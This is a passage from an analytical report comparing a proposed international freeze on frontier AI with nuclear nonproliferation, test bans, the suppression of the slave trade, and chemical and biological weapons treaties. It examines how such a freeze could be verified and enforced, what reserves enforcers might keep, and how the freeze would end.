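NPT members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers ignore Article VI. The dispute came up again at the treaty's review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. Drafters had already weakened or removed passages on no first use, a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and a halt to producing bomb material.

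Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, although they agreed on little else. The conference finally broke down over a sentence about Iran. The United States insisted that the document say Iran could never have nuclear weapons, and Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure on both the Iran war and the five powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

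But resentment has not led many countries to leave. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn in 56 years. Most governments without nuclear weapons still prefer an unfair treaty to a region full of nuclear powers, and the inspections that reassure them about their neighbours continue whether or not a conference succeeds. Resentment has done more damage to enforcement. Some governments have refused the Additional Protocol partly because they see no reason to accept further duties while the nuclear powers neglect their own.

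American power also helped preserve the treaty. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that enforcement became much stronger after the Cold War, because countries that refused to cooperate could no longer play one superpower off against the other. If they are right, the unequal rules lasted partly because objectors had no rival superpower to turn to. A country that objected to an AI freeze could turn to China or the United States unless both enforced it.

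A freeze that also bound its enforcers would avoid the most common complaint about the NPT, which is that its rules are unequal. But the nuclear powers had a reason to enforce the NPT because each new nuclear state reduced their advantage. Members of a non-building coalition would have no such advantage to protect, so their commitment would depend mainly on how much they feared the technology.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

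A few differences between the two technologies affect how much of this record could carry over.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb, by the IAEA's yardstick | Falls to about a third each year for a given capability |
| Time needed | Usually many years | Weeks or months for a large training run |
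| Commercial product | Electricity | The frontier model itself |
| Capable actors | Dozens of industrial states | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

Nuclear inspectors focus on bomb material because, as Allison and Herzog explain, making it usually requires large plants or releases detectable traces, while engineers can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. Most plans for an AI freeze focus on chips for the same reason. The comparison weakens over time, because the laws of physics fix roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for an AI model falls. If the uranium requirement fell as fast, 25 kilograms would shrink to about 100 grams in five years, and the IAEA's whole system of accounting would stop working. A freeze that did not slow research into algorithms would have the same problem with compute.

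The record looks even less relevant because AI training can move faster than diplomacy. American officials took more than a year to get South Korea to drop its French plant, but a site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Diplomacy that slow would usually succeed only after the training run had ended. Miller's findings are more encouraging, because sanctions mostly worked by discouraging governments before they started. The threat of sanctions does not need to work quickly, but governments would have to expect inspectors to catch them.

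A country could also prepare while obeying the rules. Allison and Herzog describe hedging, in which a government builds civilian nuclear skills and equipment but puts off the decision to make a bomb. The MIRI draft would leave many countries in a similar position, with working data centres and engineers who know how to use them.

The NPT could offer reactors as a reward because a country can generate electricity without making bombs. Civilian programmes may even have helped enforcement. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that they make secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly. AI companies and their customers want the frontier model itself, so access to older models would be a much weaker reward than reactors were. Still, a country whose businesses relied on the coalition's supervised data centres would have something to lose, as South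 Korea did.

Fewer actors can build frontier AI today than could have built a bomb in 1970, which should make a freeze easier to police for a while. But the two countries best able to break it would also be in charge of enforcing it. The NPT has never had to make the United States or Russia disarm, so its successes are evidence about restraining weaker countries. South Africa did dismantle its own bombs, but at a time when Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and its government no longer saw much use for the weapons.

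## What do nuclear test bans show about stopping while staying ready to resume?

Test bans resemble a freeze whose enforcers don't build frontier AI either more closely than the NPT does, because the nuclear powers accepted the limit themselves. They kept their weapons but stopped test explosions, first from 1958 to 1961 and again since the 1990s. Each time, they had to decide how prepared to be to resume testing if a rival did.

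### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb in the Pacific, about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and fear of fallout led people in many countries to campaign against testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on President Eisenhower to do the same.

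That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October while the three powers negotiated a permanent ban. Nobody had built the posts, so the moratorium began without agreed verification. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests beforehand, and the Soviet Union carried on until 3 November. AI companies would have a similar reason to rush if governments announced a freeze's start date in advance.

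The negotiators never agreed on inspections, and the moratorium became vaguer. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union had promised not to test unless a Western power did, and France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. After another French test in April 1961, the Soviet ambassador at the talks warned that such tests might force his country to resume.

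By then each superpower expected the other to resume testing first. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history by a scientist who helped run the American tests, describes the pressure on both governments. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to resume since February 1961, and a Gallup poll in July found that Americans favoured it by more than two to one. That same month, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American envoy that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb, and that he had cheered them up by predicting that the United States would resume and free them to do so. This was close to a stag hunt, in which each side might have held back if it had been sure the other would too.

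On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. American intelligence had learned of the announcement only shortly before. The first explosion came on 1 September, and 44 more followed within 65 days. Fourteen were above a megaton. The largest remains the most powerful bomb anyone has exploded. American officials put its yield at 63 megatons, and later estimates put it at about 50.

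Nobody could have organised such a series in a few days. The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing*, an intelligence estimate dated 7 September 1961, concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided in late July to resume testing, and that work on the test sites had been going on "for many months". American officials had argued for years about whether the Soviet Union was exploding small bombs in secret, but the moratorium did not forbid preparing a test site, which a country can do without causing a tremor. Inspectors of an AI freeze would likewise need to look for preparations, such as a large stock of idle chips or a new power line to an empty building, as well as for forbidden training.

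### How ready the United States was

The United States had dismantled most of its test equipment after 1958, and in June 1961 it disbanded the task force that ran its Pacific tests. The country had two sets of tunnels and four drilled holes in Nevada. Officials thought these would allow perhaps four tests with useful measurements.

The United States could have done more to prepare to resume testing, but officials feared that visible preparations would damage the negotiations. Planners had instructions to do nothing that journalists might notice, so they put off drilling holes and buying cable. In July 1961 reporters toured the site anyway and wrote about the tunnels. John Foster, who directed one of the two weapons laboratories, suggested taking advantage of the publicity to get on with construction, but officials in Washington refused. The Soviet Union could hide its preparations more easily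 because it had no free press.

President Kennedy announced on 5 September that underground tests would resume, and the first took place ten days later. The official in charge had told the laboratories that keeping to the schedule mattered more than what they learned from the test. Atmospheric tests did not begin until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion, because the United States had to assemble a new task force and get permission to use Britain's Christmas Island. High-altitude tests went worse. One rocket broke up about a minute after launch, and a shot called Bluegill succeeded only on the fourth attempt, in October 1962.

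A country can therefore respond publicly to a rival long before it can match what the rival is doing. If a country enforcing an AI freeze took eight months to restart serious work, a defector with 10,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, about 80 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

It is less clear that better American preparation would have kept the Soviet Union from testing. The intelligence estimate attributed the decision to the Soviet armed forces' need to develop weapons, especially missile defences, and to the Berlin crisis, in which Khrushchev wanted to look strong. It did not mention American unreadiness as a motive.

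### The safeguards of 1963

Kennedy's practical lesson from the episode was that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while its diplomats were still negotiating. "If they fool us twice, it is our fault," he said. In August 1963 the three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs could probably have blocked it in the Senate, and they supported it only after the administration promised four safeguards. Ogle's colleagues, who finished his book after his death, described how the safeguards had fared by 1985.

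| Safeguard | Result by 1985 |
|---|---|
| Keep testing underground | Continued |
| Keep the weapons laboratories strong | Largely successful |
| Stay ready to test in the atmosphere | Lapsed in 1975 |
| Get better at detecting other countries' tests | Neglected for years, then revived |

The laboratories stayed strong largely because their staff still had bombs to test. To stay ready for atmospheric testing, the Air Force kept specially equipped aircraft and held regular exercises with the scientists, and at first the government paid for all of this willingly. But as a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, the money went to other programmes. The Air Force withdrew in 1975, and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the promise to be able to resume. The aircraft and islands were put to other uses, and the people who knew how to run such tests retired, so that very few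 were left by 1985.

Ogle's colleagues concluded that a country can resume testing quickly only if it gives the necessary people useful, closely related work. The United States managed an underground test within two weeks in 1961 because its scientists were already working on nuclear rockets, research on detecting explosions, and a scheme to dig canals and harbours with bombs, though nobody had planned this work as a reserve. Ogle's colleagues came from the weapons laboratories, which had an interest in more testing, but the twelve-year decline in readiness for atmospheric testing supports their conclusion.

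Researchers in an AI freeze could likewise do related work by studying the safety of existing models, testing them for dangerous abilities and keeping them running. This would preserve more skill than paying them to wait, but it is the same skill a government would need to cheat on the freeze.

The laboratories used the same reasoning to argue for exceptions. When President Carter tried to negotiate a complete ban in the late 1970s, they and the Joint Chiefs persuaded the administration that the ban should last only a few years and allow very small nuclear explosions, partly to keep their staff in practice. AI companies would probably ask for small training runs on the same grounds. The MIRI draft already allows runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, which might be enough to maintain researchers' basic skills but not their experience of running a cluster of 100,000 chips.

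### More than thirty years without American tests

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. In September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The United States replaced testing with a programme called stockpile stewardship. Scientists simulate explosions on supercomputers and take ageing weapons apart to inspect them. In Nevada they run "subcritical" experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. Every year, the heads of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces tell the president whether the weapons still work and whether any need to be tested. According to a Hoover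 Institution analysis, no American official has argued that the country must resume testing for technical reasons.

Stewardship works as a substitute for testing because its main aim is to keep old designs reliable. The United States had also learned more from testing than other countries, having run 1,030 tests to the Soviet Union's 715 and China's 45, so it gave up the least by stopping. An AI freeze would work similarly for people content to run today's models. But most companies and armed forces want better models, and any substitute that provided them would defeat the purpose of the freeze.

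### What the monitors can detect

The CTBT's monitoring network will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. It detects vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and very low-frequency sound in the air, and it samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. Its designers wanted it to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere. It picked up all six North Korean tests, including the first, which was probably under a kiloton and took place before many of the stations existed. It found radioactive xenon after some of the tests, which showed that they were nuclear, but none after the 2009 test.

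Much smaller explosions are still hard to identify. In February 2026, American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75. If an ordinary underground nuclear test caused it, the yield was about ten or twenty tons of TNT (at most 0.02 kilotons). Robert Floyd, who runs the monitoring organisation, said the network had recorded two very small events that day, but the data were not enough to identify their cause.

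A country could also muffle a larger test by exploding the bomb in a big underground cavity, which is called decoupling. The American nuclear weapons agency says its scientists set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the accusations against China.

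The ban can survive some doubt about very small tests because a country can learn only a limited amount from them. A 2012 study by the US National Research Council, which the Hoover analysis summarises, found that tests of one to 100 tons could help the United States, Russia and China modernise their arsenals and develop low-yield weapons. New types of strategic weapon would probably need several tests of many kilotons, which the network would be likely to detect. A compute ceiling lacks this protection because researchers can learn a great deal from experiments on a few chips.

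### A treaty that never took effect

The CTBT takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can hold it up. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be on the same footing as the United States. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing, including those of China, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

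Until the treaty is in force, its members cannot use it to demand an inspection where they suspect a test. Floyd says in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising such an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, with an imaginary test and planted evidence. They could not yet do a real one in China. The monitoring stations work, but The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that a shortage of money threatens them.

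On 30 October 2025 Trump posted that he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not be nuclear explosions. Officials later said the president meant to match secret Russian and Chinese tests, but they have not said how large an American test might be. President Vladimir Putin has said Russia would respond in kind if the United States tested.

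A year later the moratorium still appeared to be holding. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), said in October 2026 that no state was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported the same month that the Trump administration was pushing for the United States and China to let each other visit their nuclear sites.

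The United States could not quickly carry out its threat. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimates that the United States would need at least 36 months to resume contained underground tests, and The New York Times' *Trump’s call to resume nuclear testing after decades* describes equipment in Nevada that has broken down or disappeared. The United States could test within two weeks during the moratorium that failed after three years, but it has kept the present one for more than thirty years while losing most of its readiness. This suggests that readiness matters less than other things, such as whether governments expect to gain from a general return to testing. It does not prove that readiness is useless, because the Cold War ended between the two moratoriums and computers improved enormously. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports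 that specialists expect other countries to resume testing if the United States did, which would give those countries a chance to catch up.

### How much should an AI enforcer keep in reserve?

Members of a non-building coalition could keep some capacity to resume frontier development. Their reserve might include chips, research teams and copies of the strongest models, which they would lock away and not use. A potential defector would then expect to gain only a short head start by breaking the freeze. But a reserve that lets a government respond to cheating within a week would also let that government cheat just as quickly.

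How long a government would need to resume depends on what it kept. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about four months as the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, and 12 months as the shortest planned build time for one that uses a gigawatt of power. In the table below, the first two rows are rough guesses, and the last uses Scher and colleagues' estimate for rebuilding the chip industry.

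| What the enforcers keep | Time to restart large-scale training | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Idle clusters, full research teams and stored frontier models | Hours or days | Any member could break out almost immediately |
| Clusters running permitted AI, with researchers doing safety work | Days or weeks | A restart would take chips away from existing users |
| Chips in sealed storage, with no data centre to put them in | About 4 to 12 months | A quick defector might finish first |
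| No large stock of chips and no advanced chip factories | A decade or more | The enforcers cannot threaten to resume |

The MIRI draft is closest to the second row, which is probably as much readiness as a freeze could tolerate. The chips would do useful work, and inspectors would already be watching them. Idle clusters would save a defector only a few days, and a rival would have good reason to ask what they were for. Sealed storage would be safer if the enforcers trusted their inspectors to give several months' warning, but the chips could become outdated. If other countries' chips kept getting 1.6 times more efficient each year, after five years in storage a chip would do about a tenth as much work per watt as a new one. A working ban on new chip designs would prevent this.

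Stored models do not wear out, and a government could put them to work within hours, for example to defend its computer networks against a defector's AI. But a thief who copied one would skip months of forbidden training, so the enforcers would need to guard the models better than companies guard theirs today. A rival would also want proof that nobody was using them in secret.

Requiring two keys to unlock a reserve could make it less threatening. Finke mentions proposals in which members hold the keys to each other's AI hardware and can stop it by withholding them. If the United States and China each had to unlock a shared reserve, neither could use it to cheat, but they could use it together against a third country. The drawback is that neither could use it against the other, which is the case each would worry about most.

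Secrecy would make any reserve look worse. In July 1961 the physicist Norman Ramsey, who was advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that the United States should dig its test holes and even put bombs in them if that would help. He thought that if the world found out, it would see that the country was serious. The United States did not follow his advice, so nobody knows whether Khrushchev would have taken the holes as a warning or as an excuse. In an AI freeze, members could declare their reserves and let rivals inspect them, so that rivals could at least tell whether a reserve was larger than agreed.

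A threat to resume might frighten an AI defector more than it would frighten a country that wanted to test bombs. The United States would learn relatively little from its 1,031st nuclear test, but an AI leader's next model could extend its lead. However, a government that fears catastrophe may not want to carry out the threat, as Gan's model shows. A limited response, such as using a stored model for defence, would be more credible than a return to an open race.

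### Who decides when the freeze ends?

Some supporters want a freeze to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, but somebody has to decide when that has happened. Finke looked at major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none sets conditions for ending its limits once they have done their job. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

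Finke compares several conditions for raising a compute ceiling. A good condition would track the real danger, be easy to verify and leave governments some freedom to decide.

| Condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
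| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own judgements, and the second row seems generous. A freeze might prevent incidents by keeping dangerous models from existing, so a few quiet years would be weak evidence of what would happen after it ended. Someone who wanted the freeze to continue could also cause an incident on purpose. A fixed date is simple, but companies that expected the freeze to end would start preparing beforehand, and governments would have to worry about what their rivals were preparing.

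Progress in safety is the condition that matters most, but nobody can yet define it well. A council of experts could estimate the risk of human extinction, or decide whether researchers had solved a list of agreed problems. Governments might reject its answer because they cared more about unemployment or about falling behind. Finke therefore suggests that governments set the conditions later. The freeze would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would need the parties' agreement. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the freeze by two years or let it end.

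The freeze could either end or continue by default if the governments agree on nothing. If it ends, a government that wants to build only has to keep refusing to agree. If it continues, the most cautious government can prolong it indefinitely, and the impatient ones may leave. Finke would let any party withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, roughly the time in which an outsider could build a large data centre. A great power could therefore leave under either rule.

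The rule would still affect who got the blame, and governments care about that. According to the American estimate of September 1961, Soviet leaders had earlier expected the United States to resume testing first and take the blame. If a freeze continues by default, the government that ends it has to announce and explain its decision. That favours a freeze without an end date, though governments might be less willing to sign one.

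Expert advice can also lose its influence quickly. In July 1961 a panel of scientists appointed by Kennedy concluded in a draft report that no particular weapons test was urgent, and that political considerations should decide whether to resume testing in the near future. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union conducted a test, and within days Kennedy ordered American testing to resume.

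## Can states enforce a ban on something they do not have?

Some governments have tried to stop others from doing or having what they had given up themselves. Britain ended its own slave trade and then spent about sixty years suppressing that of other countries. The United States joined bans on biological and chemical weapons that required it to destroy its own. Nuclear test bans are different because countries that stop testing still have their bombs.

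### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain gave up a business it dominated when Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807. Its ships had carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar with slave labour. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls the campaign that followed the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

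Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost an estimated 1.78 percent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly of disease off West Africa. But the ships, diplomats and courts used to suppress the trade cost only 0.05 percent of national income. Nearly all the rest came from giving up the slave trade and slavery itself, including lost trade, more expensive sugar and compensation to slave owners after Parliament voted in 1833 to free the colonies' slaves. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after 1807, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. The members of an AI coalition might also find that inspectors cost far less than the business their own companies gave up.

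British abolitionists had expected other countries to follow Britain quickly. By 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all agreed in principle to end the slave trade, but none of them would accept effective enforcement. International law protected merchant ships in peacetime, so the Royal Navy could not search a foreign ship without its government's permission. Slave traders sailed under the flag of a country that had not given permission, often the United States. Although Britain had by far the strongest navy, traders shipped an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850.

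Britain tried to close the gaps with a series of treaties, seeking the right to search ships, joint courts to try the crews, and permission to condemn a ship that was obviously equipped for slaving even if it had no slaves aboard. A ban on undeclared chip clusters would work like this last rule, because inspectors could act before anyone started a forbidden training run.

Britain eventually stopped seeking weaker countries' consent to search their ships. Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845. In June 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. That September, Brazil passed a law against the trade and began to enforce it. Britain was much more careful with strong countries. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether suspected slavers were entitled to fly the American flag, then backed down when the United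 States objected. French anger over searches forced it to suspend an agreement with France in 1845. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war. Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

The Royal Navy's anti-slavery patrols were large but stopped only a small part of the trade. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), more than 14 percent of the fleet was on anti-slavery duty at the peak. Over the whole campaign the navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but traders shipped about 2.1 million between 1811 and 1850 alone. The largest fall came when Brazil closed its market. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 percent of the trade, but they include the effects of its coercion of Brazil and Cuba. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* is more sceptical of the campaign and recommends using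 force sparingly, though it warns that the alternatives are not easy either. An AI coalition might similarly achieve more by getting governments to police their own territory than by pursuing each secret project from outside.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence through decades of failure mainly to domestic politics. Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England, formed the core of the abolitionist movement. They thought God would punish the country for slavery and other corruption, and they wanted to end the slave trade as part of reforming England. They made up about 21 percent of voters after the electoral reform of 1832. In national elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties were between 4 and 16 percentage points apart, so either party risked defeat if it lost the Dissenters' votes.

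A committed minority could therefore keep an expensive policy in place if both parties needed its votes. Supporters of an AI freeze say that voters' own lives are at risk, which is a simpler argument than the abolitionists had. But they are warning about a catastrophe that has not happened, while the abolitionists could describe what was happening on slave ships at the time.

### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

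In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. His advisers considered such weapons slow and unpredictable, and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that biological weapons might give a poorer country a cheap way to kill on a huge scale. Giving them up therefore suited the United States whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. By 1973 the Americans had destroyed their stocks.

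The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, and tens of thousands of people came to work on weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and the dispute lasted for years. Western governments learned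 how large the programme was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Soviet scientists did not even believe that the Americans had given up the weapons. Ken Alibek, later Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the American programme had continued in secret. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991, and emigrated to the United States the next year. If American companies stopped building frontier AI, Chinese officials might be just as suspicious until they could see inside the data centres.

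The Soviet violation did little harm to American security, because the United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation and a weapon that its owner has to hide cannot deter anyone. A secret superintelligence project could be far more dangerous, because its owner might gain an economic or military advantage without revealing where it came from.

Members later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected a draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. A small laboratory can grow dangerous microbes with the same equipment that makes vaccines, so this is close to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspectors need more access than a country can safely give. No member used the convention's procedure for complaints to the Security Council until 2022, when Russia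 accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine and the Council declined to investigate.

### Chemical weapons and the inspectors in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has been much more successful. Members must declare any chemical weapons they own and destroy them while inspectors watch. The inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, also visit ordinary chemical plants. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American, and they have destroyed all of it.

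Destroying the weapons took much longer than planned. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline, partly because people living near the storage sites opposed burning the chemicals there. So for most of the convention's history, its two most powerful members still had large stocks. They could enforce the ban while disarming because each could see the other's stocks shrinking and neither relied on these weapons for its defence.

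The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined it. In 1997 American chemical manufacturers urged the Senate to ratify it, partly because they expected to lose foreign sales otherwise. A group of countries can therefore use trade limits to win support for a ban from a great power's own industry. But the ban cost these manufacturers little because they sold plastics, medicines and pesticides, whereas AI companies would lose their main product under a freeze.

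Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of attack. In August 2013 its army fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into suburbs of Damascus, killing hundreds of people, perhaps more than a thousand. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes, and Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes, which ships had carried out of the country by June 2014. Obama did not need chemical weapons to make this threat, because Syria's government feared American aircraft and missiles.

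But the Syrian government had not declared everything, and it soon began dropping chlorine on towns held by rebels. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed around 90 people. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base involved, and a year later, after an attack on Douma, it bombed three more sites with Britain and France. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for several attacks, until Russia used its veto in late 2017 to end their mandate. OPCW members then voted to create their own investigation team, which Russia could not veto, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

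After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it wanted to examine more than 100 sites that might be connected to chemical weapons. His government had declared fewer than 30. Inspectors had spent over a decade asking about gaps in the declaration and had not been able to resolve them.

Russia probably kept some chemical weapons hidden too. Attackers used Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet scientists had developed, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Siberia in 2020. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A poisoner needs only a tiny amount, and no inspection system could have ruled out a hidden stock that small. The OPCW can tolerate that uncertainty because a few grams cannot win a war, but a copy of a finished AI model would fit on a drive small enough to carry in a bag.

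### What the enforcers still had

Researchers already use arms control to design rules for AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines the powers, governance and violations of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports. Whether a country can enforce a ban on something it does not have also depends on what other power it has and what a violator could do to it.

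| | Slave trade | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the enforcer gave up | A trade it had dominated | A weapon it did not need | A weapon it did not need, over 26 years |
| What power it kept | The strongest navy | Nuclear and conventional forces | Nuclear and conventional forces, sanctions |
| How well it could detect cheating | Often well at sea, but the law limited searches | Poorly, before the defections | Well for declared stocks and major attacks, poorly for small hidden stocks |
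| What a cheat gained | Profit | A weapon it had to hide | Terror and a local military advantage |

Britain used warships to suppress the slave trade, and the United States used conventional missiles to strike a Syrian air base over the use of sarin. These cases are good evidence that enforcers do not need to match a defector's weapons if they have some other power that the defector fears.

None of the cheats gained the means to defeat the enforcer, though. Each slave ship that escaped was a disaster for the people on board, but it did not weaken the Royal Navy, which could try again the following week, so Britain could fail for forty years and still succeed eventually. An AI coalition might not recover from one failure, because a defector with much better AI might resist the sanctions and cyberattacks meant to stop it.

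The enforcers were also strong countries that mostly coerced weaker ones. Britain attacked Brazil but backed down against the United States, and Western governments bombed Syria but not Russia. A coalition of countries without leading AI developers would be weaker than the countries it had to stop, the United States and China.

### How middle powers might try to stop superpowers

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, Amadori and colleagues (2025) propose that states without frontier AI enforce a ban on it. The term "middle power" has no settled definition (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Here it means a country, such as Canada, France, Japan or India, with real economic or military weight but no leading AI developer.

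The proposal builds on the same group's *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, and the leader could eventually dominate everyone else. A middle power could ally with a superpower and hope to keep its independence afterwards, which the group calls the "Vassal's Wager". But if the superpower lost control of its AI, the ally would be destroyed too. Amadori and colleagues conclude that middle powers should try to stop all development of superintelligence without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree.

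Members would accept limits and inspections like those in the MIRI draft. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population, so the first countries to sign would not have to confront a superpower alone. The EU and India together would probably qualify, with about 22 percent of output at market exchange rates and 23 percent of population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would easily meet the economic condition, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

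From the start, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider's work became more dangerous, members would tighten the export controls and then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify which breach led to which penalty. All members would act together, so that a superpower could not easily single one out for retaliation.

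The most extreme measure is force, which members would justify as self-defence by treating the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about when, if ever, a country may strike first. Many would probably deny that research can count as an attack. Few middle powers could strike a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, and none could do so without risking war with a nuclear power. The proposal therefore depends on economic pressure.

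Amadori and colleagues hope that this pressure would eventually turn the superpowers against each other. If China joined, for example, it could help isolate the United States, which would then have to choose between joining too and facing most of the world economy alone. The threat works only if each superpower thinks the other might join. To join, a superpower would have to stop its own AI work, which it might hesitate to do while its rival was still building.

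### The coalition's hold on chips

The coalition would have more leverage over the United States than its members' lack of AI companies suggests, because Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan. In principle, one determined country could disrupt production. If each of the four independently had a 30 percent chance of resisting American pressure, the chance that at least one would resist would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent.

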